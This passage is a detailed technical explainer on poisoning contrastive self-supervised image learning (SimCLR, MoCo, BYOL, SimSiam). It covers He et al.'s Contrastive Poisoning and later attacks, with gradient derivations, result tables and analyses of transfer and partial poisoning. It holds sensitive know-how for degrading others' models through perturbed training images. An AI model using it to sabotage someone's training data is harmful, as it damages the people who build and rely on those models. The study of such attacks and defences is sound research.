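$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial R} = 0.299\,(g_R+g_G+g_B), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial G} = 0.587\,(g_R+g_G+g_B), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial B} = 0.114\,(g_R+g_G+g_B)$$

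Suppose the three gradients at one pixel of the view are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 0.4. The gradients on the noise are then about 0.12, 0.23 and 0.05. All three are positive, so the program lowers the noise by 0.8 levels in every colour. The grey value also falls by 0.8, so the loss falls by about 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 (in the units the gradients use).

If the program skipped this calculation and applied the view's gradients directly to the original pixel, it would lower red and blue but raise green. Green has the largest weight, so the grey value would rise by 0.14 levels. The loss would rise by about 0.06, making the poison worse.

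The gradients from a grey view always have the same sign for all three colours of a pixel. They therefore favour noise that makes pixels lighter or darker, which survives conversion to grey, over noise that raises one colour and lowers another, which may be lost.

Saturation changes mix the original image with its grey version:

$$O_R = r_s R + (1-r_s)(0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B), \qquad \frac{\partial O_R}{\partial R} = r_s + 0.299\,(1-r_s)$$

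The image stays the same when $r_s = 1$ and turns grey when $r_s = 0$. Contrast changes mix the image with its average grey level, so every value in the original slightly affects every value in the view. He et al. also treat hue changes as differentiable.

Cropping changes the positions of pixels, so the program has to trace each gradient back to the right pixel in the original image. Suppose a view shows the top left quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, 16 by 16 pixels, enlarged to 32 by 32 by copying the nearest pixel. Each original pixel fills a block of four pixels in the view, and its gradient is the sum of the four gradients in that block. The 768 pixels outside the crop get no gradient from this view. If the program didn't trace gradients back, it would apply the gradient from the view's bottom right corner to a part of the image that the view doesn't contain.

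When a view has gone through several augmentations, the chain rule combines their derivatives. He et al. wrote their own code for this, based on the design of Kornia, an open-source library of differentiable image operations. They did not use Kornia because its image-processing software differs from that of PyTorch, which they used for training.

The evidence for this step is indirect, because their published ablation concerns the momentum encoder. Wang and colleagues also computed gradients through contrastive augmentations when they generated error-minimising noise, and the resulting noise harmed SimCLR far more than ordinary error-minimising noise did. But the two kinds of noise also differed in how strongly the poisoner augmented the images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient.

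### Passing gradients back through the momentum encoder

In SimCLR both views go through the same encoder, and the gradient flows back through both. In MoCo and BYOL one view goes through the main encoder and the other through the momentum encoder. Write $q$ for the output of the main encoder's side and $k$ for the output of the momentum encoder's side. Both views contain the same noise $\delta$, so its full gradient has two terms:

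$$\nabla_\delta\, \ell = \Big(\frac{\partial q}{\partial \delta}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial q} + \Big(\frac{\partial k}{\partial \delta}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial k}$$

Ordinary training can leave out the term for $k$ because gradient descent never changes the momentum encoder's weights directly. A poisoner who copies the standard code also leaves it out, and so treats $k$ as fixed. But changing the noise moves both $q$ and $k$, so a step that brings $q$ closer to the old $k$ may also move the new $k$ away.

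Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to one noise value is −0.2 through the main encoder and +0.5 through the momentum encoder, which adds up to +0.3. A program that uses only the main encoder's gradient would raise the noise value by 0.8 levels, and the loss would rise by about 0.24. A program that uses both gradients would lower the noise value by the same amount, and the loss would fall by about 0.24.

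He et al. call the version with both terms the dual-branch scheme. It changes only the noise updates, and the momentum encoder's weights still follow the slow average. They compared it with the single-branch scheme on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on clean test images when the poisoner and the trainer use the same algorithm. Lower accuracy means a more effective poison.

| Noise | Algorithm | Gradient through main encoder only | Gradient through both encoders |
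|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise | MoCo v2 | 74.8% | 55.1% |
| Sample-wise | BYOL | 79.9% | 59.6% |
| Class-wise | MoCo v2 | 71.6% | 61.9% |
| Class-wise | BYOL | 66.7% | 56.9% |

The extra gradient lowers accuracy by about 20 points for sample-wise noise and about 10 for class-wise noise. He et al. also tried each kind of noise on the other algorithms. The dual-branch scheme lowered accuracy more in all twelve comparisons, by 6.5 to 20.3 points.

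"Indiscriminate Poisoning of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning" attributes the benefit of using the full gradient to noise that can alter the momentum encoder's output as well as the main encoder's. But in four of the twelve comparisons, the trainer used SimCLR, which has no momentum encoder, and accuracy still fell by an extra 6.5 to 11.0 points. The benefit therefore can't come only from misleading a momentum encoder. Using the full gradient probably also produces noise that makes two views easier for encoders in general to match.

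### How the shortcut affects the encoder

The earlier example of the contrastive loss had one positive partner and two negatives, at a temperature of 0.5. With similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.0, the loss was 0.31. Now suppose the noise provides a perfect shortcut, so that the two views of each image have identical features, with a similarity of 1, and the features of the three images are as far apart as possible. The three images are then like points spaced evenly around a circle, which have a similarity of −0.5 to each other.

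The exponentials are $e^{2} = 7.39$ for the positive and $e^{-1} = 0.37$ for each of the two negatives. They add up to 8.13, so the positive's share is 0.91 and the loss is $-\log 0.91$, about 0.095. The slope of the loss with respect to the positive similarity has shrunk from 0.54 to 0.18, so further training changes the encoder less.

The same encoder may do badly on images without the noise. If the two views of a clean image have a similarity of only 0.2, and the negatives have similarities of 0.1, the loss is about 0.97, compared with 1.10 for guessing among the three candidates. The trainer sees only the loss on poisoned images, so they would think training was going well.

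He et al. found this pattern when they trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 images with class-wise noise. They tracked the alignment and uniformity losses during training on both the poisoned images and the clean originals, and the alignment loss was far lower on the poisoned images. They also measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the features of two views of the same image. It was always close to 0 for poisoned images but reached as much as 1 for clean ones, where the two feature vectors were at right angles.

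With sample-wise noise, the gap between the two alignment losses was larger still. This fits the greater damage that sample-wise noise does to SimCLR.

Wang and colleagues independently measured the same effect. After training on Contrastive Poisoning, SimCLR's alignment loss was 0.55 higher on clean images than on poisoned ones. This means the cosine similarity between two views of a clean image was on average about 0.28 lower than between two views of a poisoned image. For ordinary error-minimising noise, the difference in similarity was about 0.03.

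He and colleagues conclude that the noise mainly provides a shortcut for alignment. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it also affects uniformity. They found a uniformity gap of 0.87, meaning that clean images were bunched more closely together than poisoned ones. One would expect this if the encoder had been distinguishing images partly by their noise, which clean images lack.

### Noise that identifies an image

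Sample-wise noise can identify a single image. Both views of an image carry traces of the same perturbation, and views of other images carry different ones, so an encoder can match the two views by recognising the perturbation. Noise designed to poison supervised learning mostly identifies the image's class instead.

He et al. repeated Yu's test on sample-wise noise made against SimCLR and found that a linear classifier could not separate it by class. They also plotted the noise with t-SNE, a method that places similar items near each other on a flat map. Unlike noise made against supervised learning, the SimCLR noise did not form clusters by class, because the contrastive loss gives the poisoner no reason to create them.

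Class-wise noise has only ten patterns, one for each class. A classifier can easily tell these patterns apart, which is why the noise also works against supervised training. SimCLR has to distinguish images of the same class, which share a pattern, so it still has to use the pictures themselves. This may explain why class-wise noise harms SimCLR less.

BYOL has no negatives, so its encoder never has to distinguish between images of the same class. If this explanation is right, class-wise noise should be at less of a disadvantage against BYOL than against MoCo v2, which does use negatives. In the ablation, class-wise noise was weaker than sample-wise noise against MoCo v2 but slightly stronger against BYOL, where accuracy was 56.9% with class-wise noise and 59.6% with sample-wise noise. That 2.7-point difference is too small to prove much.

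The noise also looks different. On their conference poster, He and colleagues describe it as having high-frequency patterns, meaning its values change over short distances. The class-wise noise looks like a chessboard whether the poisoner made it with SimCLR, MoCo v2 or BYOL. They suggest that this similarity across algorithms may be why class-wise noise made with one also works against the others.

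A chessboard of light and dark pixels is well suited to surviving contrastive augmentations. Suppose the noise adds 8 levels to all three colour channels of one pixel and subtracts 8 from those of its neighbour. Converting the image to grey keeps the difference of 16 levels, and multiplying brightness by 1.2 increases it to 19.2. Cropping moves the pattern and may enlarge it, but a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so it can detect a repeated texture wherever it appears.

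## How much damage does Contrastive Poisoning do, and when does it weaken?

Contrastive Poisoning does the most damage when every training image carries the noise and the poisoner knows which algorithm the trainer will run. Under those conditions, it lowered accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points, depending on the dataset and algorithm. The damage can be much smaller when the trainer uses a different algorithm, and it shrinks quickly when some images are clean.

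### Accuracy when the poisoner knows the algorithm

He and colleagues generated the noise with a ResNet-18 encoder, trained a new ResNet-18 on the poisoned images with the same contrastive algorithm, and fitted a probe on clean data. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. ImageNet-100 contains 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with about 126,700 training images and 5,000 test images. As a control, they trained on images with uniform random noise within the same budget.

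| Dataset | Algorithm | Clean | Random noise | Sample-wise poison | Class-wise poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 91.8% | 90.4% | 44.9% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 91.8% | 90.1% | 55.1% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 92.2% | 90.7% | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 63.6% | 58.5% | 19.9% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | MoCo v2 | 65.2% | 59.8% | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 65.3% | 61.0% | 41.9% | 39.2% |
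| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 69.3% | 67.5% | 48.2% | 55.6% |

Random noise lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points, so a small part of the drop that Contrastive Poisoning causes there would occur with any noise of this size.

Sample-wise noise did more damage in every case except BYOL, where class-wise noise did slightly more, by 2.7 points. The same gap appears with BYOL on CIFAR-100, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but He and colleagues report no error bars.

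Even under the strongest attack, accuracy stays well above chance. SimCLR still reaches 44.9% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and accuracy on ImageNet-100 is 48.2%, where guessing would give 1%. Poisons designed for supervised learning had done more damage to networks trained with labels, reducing their CIFAR-10 accuracy to between 6% and 20%.

Accuracy fell 21 points on ImageNet-100, less than half of SimCLR's drop on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues don't explain the difference, and several things changed at once. The images are larger and more varied, and training used batches of 128 images instead of 512 and lasted 200 passes instead of 1,000. They tested only SimCLR on this dataset, and generating the noise for it took 20 to 30 hours on four graphics cards.

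Wang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR experiments, as did Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*. Both groups measured 38.7% for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 when the poisoner also used SimCLR. On CIFAR-100 they measured 10.5% and 8.6%, about half the original 19.9%. Both fitted the probe to poisoned images, which may account for some of the difference. The attack still reproduces, and the original paper doesn't seem to have overstated its strength.

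### Damage on other clean datasets

The poisoner usually can't know which images people will later use the encoder on, so a poison that worked only on the original classes would be of limited use.

He and colleagues tested this by training SimCLR on poisoned images, freezing the encoder, and fitting the probe to a different, clean dataset. One dataset they used for the probe was STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images and 8,000 test images in ten classes.

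| Encoder trained on | Probe fitted and tested on | Clean encoder | Sample-wise poison | Class-wise poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 47.2% | 16.7% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 78.2% | 43.1% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 59.9% | 62.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | STL-10 | 82.0% | 67.8% | 71.6% |

Accuracy fell on every dataset, so the trainer can't avoid the damage by using the encoder for a new task with clean labelled images. With sample-wise noise, the CIFAR-10 encoder lost 35 points on STL-10 and about 31 on CIFAR-100, compared with 47 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet-100 encoder lost 14 and 13 points on the other datasets, compared with 21 on ImageNet-100.

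STL-10 is a fairly close test for an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, because the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. CIFAR-100 has different classes and gives better evidence that the encoder lacks generally useful features. All of these tasks involve classifying everyday objects, and He and colleagues did not test other uses of an encoder, such as locating objects in a picture.

### A trainer who picks another algorithm

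The poisoner generates the noise using one learning algorithm, but the trainer may use another. He et al. tested every combination of SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL on CIFAR-10. The two later groups repeated the test and added SimSiam as a fourth choice for the trainer.

Each cell below gives three accuracies, from He and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, in that order, for noise that the original method generates. The figures from He and colleagues are for sample-wise noise and a clean probe.

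| Noise made on | Trainer uses SimCLR | Trainer uses MoCo v2 | Trainer uses BYOL | Trainer uses SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 44.9 / 38.7 / 38.7 | 82.0 / 69.3 / 78.7 | 85.4 / 79.5 / 87.3 | – / 29.2 / 39.1 |
| MoCo v2 | 54.9 / 53.7 / 44.9 | 55.1 / 47.9 / 44.8 | 71.1 / 56.8 / 72.8 | – / 47.1 / 50.2 |
| BYOL | 65.1 / 39.3 / 47.2 | 64.2 / 32.7 / 38.4 | 59.6 / 41.8 / 53.8 | – / 37.9 / 33.0 |

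Contrastive Poisoning is weaker when the noise is made on SimCLR. That noise severely damages SimCLR, but a trainer who switches to BYOL recovers most of the lost accuracy, reaching 80% to 87% in all three studies. Noise made on MoCo or BYOL transfers much better to SimCLR, limiting its accuracy to 65% or less every time.

The results for noise generated with BYOL vary most between the studies. Wang and colleagues say they focus on sample-wise attacks, but their BYOL noise on CIFAR-10 also ruined a supervised network's accuracy. In the other tests, only class-wise noise did that, so they may have used class-wise noise for this result.

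The poor transfer of SimCLR-made noise also matters less on CIFAR-100. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the noise reduced MoCo's accuracy to 30.7% and BYOL's to 22.6%. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it reduced them to 35.7% and 39.4%. Clean training gave between 63% and 68%, so a trainer who switched from SimCLR to MoCo or BYOL still lost at least 25 points.

He and colleagues found that class-wise noise transfers more evenly. Class-wise noise made on BYOL left accuracy at 60.7% for SimCLR, 61.8% for MoCo and 56.9% for BYOL. They recommend it as the best compromise when the trainer's algorithm is unknown. Class-wise noise made on MoCo was almost as good, with accuracies between 59.5% and 61.9%. Even class-wise noise made on SimCLR affected all three about equally, though less strongly, leaving accuracies of 67% to 68%.

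The algorithm used to generate the noise seems to matter more than whether the noise is class-wise or sample-wise. Sample-wise noise generated with BYOL held accuracy to 65.1% or less for all three algorithms, only about 3 points above the worst result for class-wise noise. Sample-wise noise needs no labels, so an attacker with unlabelled images could use BYOL to get most of the benefit of class-wise noise.

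Liu and colleagues generated noise with the alignment and uniformity losses instead of any one algorithm's loss, and report that it transferred better between contrastive algorithms. This fits the explanation that the noise makes views easy to match, since every contrastive algorithm trains the model to match views.

### Does a momentum encoder protect the trainer?

He et al. conclude that algorithms with a momentum encoder are more robust. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack left MoCo at 55.1% accuracy and BYOL at 56.9%, compared with 44.9% for SimCLR. They believe this is because the noise must also make the outputs of two different encoders agree.

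The paper states this as a belief and doesn't test it directly. Its comparison of gradients through one or both encoders can't settle it, because adding the second gradient also strengthened the noise against SimCLR. A direct test would change only how slowly the momentum encoder follows the main one.

The claim is also doubtful for MoCo. On CIFAR-100, MoCo lost 43.4 points and SimCLR lost 43.7. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the most damaging noise for each method left MoCo at 38.4% and SimCLR at 38.7%. BYOL did keep an advantage over SimCLR in both sets of re-runs, though only of a few points on CIFAR-100.

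SimSiam tests the explanation better than anything in the original paper, because it resembles BYOL but has no momentum encoder. With noise generated on SimCLR, Wang and colleagues measured 29.2% accuracy for SimSiam and 79.5% for BYOL, while Liu and colleagues measured 39.1% and 87.3%. Both groups also found lower accuracy for SimSiam than for BYOL on CIFAR-100. The two algorithms used different learning rates, but it is hard to attribute a gap of about 50 points to that alone.

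When the poisoner generated the noise on MoCo or BYOL, the gap between SimSiam and BYOL shrank to between 4 and 23 points. A momentum encoder seems to protect mainly against a poisoner who did not use one. This supports the idea that it places an extra constraint on the noise, because noise generated on SimCLR was not optimized to make two different encoders agree.

### Other network architectures

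The poisoner may also guess wrong about which network the victim will train. He et al. generated the noise using ResNet-18 and SimCLR, then used SimCLR to train five convolutional networks on the poisoned images.

| Trainer's network | Clean | Sample-wise poison | Class-wise poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 88.3% | 35.1% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.8% | 44.9% | 68.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.8% | 49.1% | 71.6% |
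| DenseNet-121 | 93.5% | 48.4% | 69.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.4% | 42.6% | 61.6% |

Sample-wise noise lowered accuracy by 44 to 53 points on every network, and class-wise noise by 21 to 28. VGG-19 lost the most under sample-wise noise, even though the poisoner had optimised the noise for ResNet-18. Changing the network therefore helps the trainer much less than changing from SimCLR to BYOL.

This experiment changed only the network. Liu and colleagues varied both the network and the algorithm when they tested their own related poison, which also targets supervised training. With SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL, accuracy stayed between 31% and 43% on every network they tried. SimSiam varied more, from 10.1% on VGG-19 to 40.3% on DenseNet-121, so a result on one network doesn't always predict the result on another. Both studies used only convolutional networks and didn't test vision transformers, a common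 type of image encoder that processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

### When only part of the data carries the noise

He et al. poisoned between 5% and 100% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and trained SimCLR on the mixture. For comparison, they also trained it on only the clean images, of which 5,000 remained when 90% of the data was poisoned.

| Share poisoned | Clean images only | Clean images plus sample-wise poison | Clean images plus class-wise poison |
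|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 44.9% | 68.0% |
| 90% | 70.6% | 59.1% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 78.6% | 72.2% | 80.7% |
| 50% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 20% | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| 10% | 89.2% | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| 5% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 89.8% |

The clean-only column is needed to separate the harm done by the poison from the effect of having fewer clean images. With 80% of the images poisoned by sample-wise noise, accuracy is 72.2%, about 20 points below the 91.8% for a fully clean dataset. Training on only the 10,000 clean images gives 78.6%, so about 13 of the 20 points come from having fewer clean images and only about 6 from training on the poisoned ones.

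Sample-wise noise clearly hurts when 90% of the training images are poisoned. Training on the full dataset then gives 59.1% accuracy, compared with 70.6% from training on only the clean images. When 50% are poisoned, including the poisoned images lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, and at 20% or less it changes accuracy by less than a point in either direction.

Class-wise noise gives the opposite result. When 90% of the images are poisoned, including them raises SimCLR's accuracy from 70.6% to 76.5%. They also help a little at every other share. With class-wise noise, SimCLR still has to use the pictures themselves, and the encoder apparently learns something useful from them.

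He and colleagues present the gradual decline as an advantage because the poisoner can control the damage by choosing how many images to alter. They also write on their project page that the attack remains effective when the dataset is only partially poisoned. That is true of sample-wise noise at 80% and 90% poisoning, but the clean-only column gives little support at 50% and none at 20% or below.

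A few clean images probably help so much because the encoder can't match their views by detecting noise. In the earlier example with two negatives, the slope of the loss with respect to the positive similarity was 0.18 for a poisoned image that offered a perfect shortcut. For the clean image whose views the encoder matched badly, it was 1.24, about seven times as much. If one image in ten were clean, the clean images would contribute about 43% of the total slope across all positive pairs. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows how a small share of clean images can have a large influence.

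Small differences in this experiment are hard to interpret. Removing 5% of the images lowers the clean-only accuracy from 91.8% to 89.5%, but removing another 5% lowers it by just 0.3 points. Either single runs vary by a point or two, or the runs on partial data used slightly different settings.

The other problem is that the clean-only runs may have been too short. If they also lasted 1,000 passes, the encoder trained on 5,000 images received about 9,800 updates, compared with about 98,000 for the full dataset. Longer training might have raised its accuracy above 70.6%. In that case, sample-wise noise would do more harm than it appears to, and the benefit of keeping images with class-wise noise would shrink and might disappear.

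Later attacks weaken even faster when some of the training images are clean. Wang and colleagues built three attacks from supervised losses and contrastive augmentations. With every image poisoned, SimCLR's accuracy was 52.4%, 39.1% and 32.3%. With 90% poisoned, it rose to 74.5%, 82.1% and 79.9%, compared with 59.1% for sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning. The two papers used different probes, but the gap supports He and colleagues' claim that their attack tolerates clean data better than others do. Liu and colleagues also found that the accuracy of models trained on their poison rises sharply as soon as the poisoned share drops below 100%.

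With half the data poisoned, a newer poison did far more harm than Contrastive Poisoning, though in ordinary classifier training. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), training on only the clean half of the data gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding the unlearnable half reduced this to 69.68%. The loss was about 21 points, compared with 1.5 for sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning at the same share. Poisoned images can therefore do substantial harm even when mixed with an equal number of clean ones, but we can't tell from this result whether this poison would work against a contrastive learner.

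### What this means for saboteurs and owners

If an attacker adds poisoned images to someone else's clean dataset, the clean-only column is the right comparison, because without the attack the trainer would have had only the clean images. Compared with that column, SimCLR's accuracy falls by 1.5 points with one poisoned image for every clean one, 6.4 points with four, and 11.5 points with nine. Few attackers could add images in these proportions to a large web dataset without being noticed.

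An attacker who can alter existing images does a little more damage, because the trainer also loses the originals. But deleting those images would do about as much damage. SimCLR scored 88.1% with 20% of the data altered by sample-wise noise and 87.9% with the same 20% missing.

An owner who only wants to stop a company from benefiting from the pictures just needs them to add nothing to the company's model. Sample-wise noise roughly achieves this at every share in the table. With class-wise noise, the company still gains from the poisoned pictures, at least when it trains with SimCLR.

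Overall accuracy is a poor measure of protection for a private person. Someone with 200 photographs in a collection of 10 million controls 0.002% of it, and removing those photographs would barely affect the encoder's accuracy. The person is more likely to worry that a model will recognise their face. An encoder trained on millions of other people's clean photographs can probably extract useful features from a new picture of this person, even if their own photographs carried noise. "Indiscriminate poisoning of contrastive self-supervised learning" does not test this case.

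The attack suits an owner who controls nearly all the images of some kind, such as the hospital with its pathology slides, but even then its effectiveness depends on whether others publish clean images of that kind. On CIFAR-10, a trainer who obtained 5,000 clean images from elsewhere and knew which ones were clean could raise SimCLR's accuracy from 44.9% to 70.6% by ignoring the 45,000 poisoned images.

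## Can one poison defeat both supervised and contrastive training?

A trainer who gets a bad model from one learning method can try another on the same images. Switching to SimCLR gets around error-minimising noise, and a trainer who has labels can get around sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning by training an ordinary classifier. To prevent both, the owner of the images needs noise that works against supervised and contrastive training at once.

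### Scoring a poison by the trainer's best result

Wang and colleagues introduced a score for this, called worst-case unlearnability. Suppose the trainer can choose from $K$ learning algorithms, and write $f_k^{\delta}$ for the classifier that algorithm $k$ produces from images with noise $\delta$. The score is the highest accuracy that any of these classifiers reaches on clean test images:

$$W(\delta) = \max_{1\le k\le K}\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f_k^{\delta}(x) = y\big]$$

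The poisoner looks for noise that stays within the budget and makes $W$ as low as possible. For a contrastive algorithm, $f_k^{\delta}$ is the encoder followed by a linear probe, which Wang and colleagues fitted on poisoned images. The five algorithms in their set are ordinary supervised training, SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam.

On CIFAR-10, the five algorithms reached accuracies of 94.5%, 38.7%, 69.3%, 79.5% and 29.2% against Sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning made on SimCLR. $W$ is the maximum, 94.5%, because the trainer can just use supervised training. Using the average, 62.2%, would make the attack look fairly strong.

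Adding an algorithm to the set can raise $W$ but never lower it, so scores from different sets aren't comparable. The score also applies only if the trainer can tell which model is best, which takes some clean labelled images. A few hundred would be enough to distinguish 94.5% from 38.7%. A trainer who has none, as in the poisoned probe, might choose the wrong model and do worse than $W$.

### Contrastive noise against a supervised trainer

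Class-wise Contrastive Poisoning already works against both supervised and contrastive training. He et al. generated class-wise noise using SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL and added it to CIFAR-10 images. Supervised networks trained on these images had accuracies of 10.2%, 10.0% and 10.1%, respectively.

Sample-wise noise has almost no effect on supervised training, because it contains no information about the label. Ren and colleagues measured 92.6% to 93.5% accuracy under this noise, compared with 93.8% on clean data. Liu and colleagues measured 93.5% to 93.8%, compared with 94.6%.

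In He and colleagues' tests, supervised training, SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL each reach at most 61.8% accuracy on data poisoned with class-wise noise made on BYOL. However, Liu and colleagues point out that a trainer can remove class-wise noise by averaging the images in a class. If pixel values vary by about 60 levels from image to image, the average of 5,000 images varies by only 60/√5,000, or about 0.8 levels. A shared perturbation of 8 levels then stands out, and the trainer can subtract it. The later attacks therefore use sample-wise noise.

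One published result doesn't fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues report 11.0% supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 for Contrastive Poisoning made on BYOL, while Liu and colleagues report 93.7%. Wang and colleagues probably used class-wise noise on CIFAR-10, since their 11.0% is close to He and colleagues' 10.1%. On CIFAR-100, their BYOL noise left supervised accuracy at 74.7%, close to the clean 77.4%, so that noise was probably sample-wise.

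This is an inference from the numbers, but it affects the ranking. The BYOL noise comes second in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, with a $W$ of 41.8%, but it would be close to last if Liu and colleagues' supervised result were used instead.

### Adding class structure to contrastive noise

Ren and colleagues wanted sample-wise noise that also reveals the label. Their attack, Transferable Unlearnable Examples (TUE), adds the Classwise Separability Discriminant to the contrastive loss. This second term measures how much the noise of different classes overlaps.

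Let $c_k$ be the average of all the perturbations in class $k$, and let $\sigma_k$ be their average distance from $c_k$. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between the averages of classes $i$ and $j$. For $M$ classes, the discriminant is

$$\mathcal{L}_S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{ij}}$$

Suppose there are two classes and each image has only two pixel values. The perturbations in the first class are (6, 3) and (6, −3), and those in the second are (−6, 3) and (−6, −3). The class averages are (6, 0) and (−6, 0), which are 12 apart, and every perturbation is 3 away from its class average. The discriminant is (3 + 3)/12, or 0.5. If the second value shrinks from ±3 to ±1, the discriminant falls to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the second value stays at ±3 but the class averages move to (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the discriminant rises to 6/4, or 1.5.

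The contrastive loss favours noise that differs from image to image, while the discriminant favours noise that is similar within a class. But noise can have both properties. At 0.17, the two perturbations in each class of the example still differ, so an encoder could use the difference to match views.

The poisoner solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255}\ L_{\text{con}}\big(f_\theta;\{x_i+\delta_i\}\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_S\big(\{\delta_i,y_i\}\big)$$

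where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the discriminant. As in Contrastive Poisoning, the program alternates between updating the encoder and the noise. The discriminant doesn't depend on the encoder's weights, so it affects only the noise updates. With SimCLR, the encoder trains for 40 passes through the data, and after every fifth of a pass the program updates every image's noise in 20 steps. Each perturbation therefore gets 4,000 steps.

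The table gives Ren and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 when the poisoner and the contrastive trainer use the same algorithm.

| Algorithm | Supervised accuracy, Contrastive Poisoning | Supervised accuracy, TUE | Contrastive accuracy, Contrastive Poisoning | Contrastive accuracy, TUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.9% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 52.4% |
| MoCo | 92.6% | 10.1% | 44.2% | 63.4% |
| SimSiam | 93.5% | 10.0% | 30.4% | 35.6% |

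Supervised accuracy falls to chance, while contrastive training recovers 5 points with SimCLR or SimSiam and 19 with MoCo. Zhu and colleagues confirmed the supervised effect in 2026, measuring 11.3% accuracy for ResNet-18 under TUE, though a vision transformer still reached 35.5%.

Class structure also makes the noise reusable. Ren and colleagues generated TUE noise on CIFAR-10 and added it to photographs of house numbers. Supervised accuracy fell to 9.8%, compared with 27.6% for error-minimising noise transferred in the same way. An owner who keeps publishing new pictures could therefore reuse old noise against supervised training, but the experiment did not test contrastive training.

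TUE doesn't solve the problem of a trainer who picks a different contrastive algorithm from the one used to make the noise. When Wang and colleagues made the noise on SimCLR, BYOL still reached 79.5%, the same as under Contrastive Poisoning. Noise made on MoCo transferred better, with a $W$ of 60.1%. Wang and colleagues also failed to reproduce Ren and colleagues' SimSiam result, measuring 81.8% instead of 35.6%.

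### Alternating between two losses on one network

Liu and colleagues' attack, Transferable Poisoning, deals with both kinds of transfer. For the contrastive part, it combines the alignment and uniformity losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}^{a} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}^{b}\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two views, and $\lambda$ is 1 by default. For the supervised part, the attack uses ordinary error-minimising noise. Both parts share one network except for the last layer, of which there are two versions, one for each loss. Each round has four stages:

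1. The program trains the shared network and the contrastive layer on the noisy images for one pass, using $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$.
2. It keeps the weights fixed and changes each image's noise in five steps to lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$.
3. It trains the shared network and the classification layer for one pass, using cross-entropy.
4. It keeps the weights fixed and changes the noise in five steps to lower the cross-entropy.

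After 300 rounds, each perturbation has had 3,000 update steps. The alternation approximates minimising $W$, because it is impossible to enumerate every algorithm a trainer might use. Liu and colleagues reason that a network just trained with one loss will tend to do best under that kind of training, so the next noise update works against whichever option is currently better for the trainer.

They compared this design with simpler combinations. Their tests include supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to treat all images of a class as positives for each other.

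| How the poisoner combines the two kinds of noise | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two separate noises, each with half the budget | 16.0% | 92.1% | 63.7% | 91.7% |
| Add two separate noises with the full budget, then clip the sum | 16.5% | 90.3% | 47.3% | 89.1% |
| Alternate, with a separate network for each loss | 17.7% | 84.1% | 50.5% | 58.2% |
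| Alternate on a shared network, the final design | 37.3% | 41.7% | 35.4% | 38.6% |

Adding two finished poisons together works badly. Liu and colleagues suggest that noise made on one network acts like random noise on an unrelated one, so each poison interferes with the other. In the table, the combined poison loses much more of its effect against contrastive training than against supervised training.

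The shared network brings the four accuracies close together but does less damage to supervised training. Ordinary supervised training reaches 37.3% accuracy, about twice its accuracy with the simpler combinations. This is a good trade if the goal is a low $W$, because lowering an accuracy that is already below the maximum doesn't reduce $W$.

The balance between the two losses also affects $W$. It rose from 41.7% to 48.1% when the program took fewer steps on the contrastive loss than on the supervised one, and to 43.6% when it took fewer supervised steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that damaging supervised training also helps against contrastive trainers, because a linear probe is a form of supervised training.

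### Supervised noise made with contrastive augmentations

Wang and colleagues generated error-minimising noise with contrastive augmentations but without a contrastive loss, and call the result augmented unlearnable examples (AUE). They made the same change to error-maximising noise to produce augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP).

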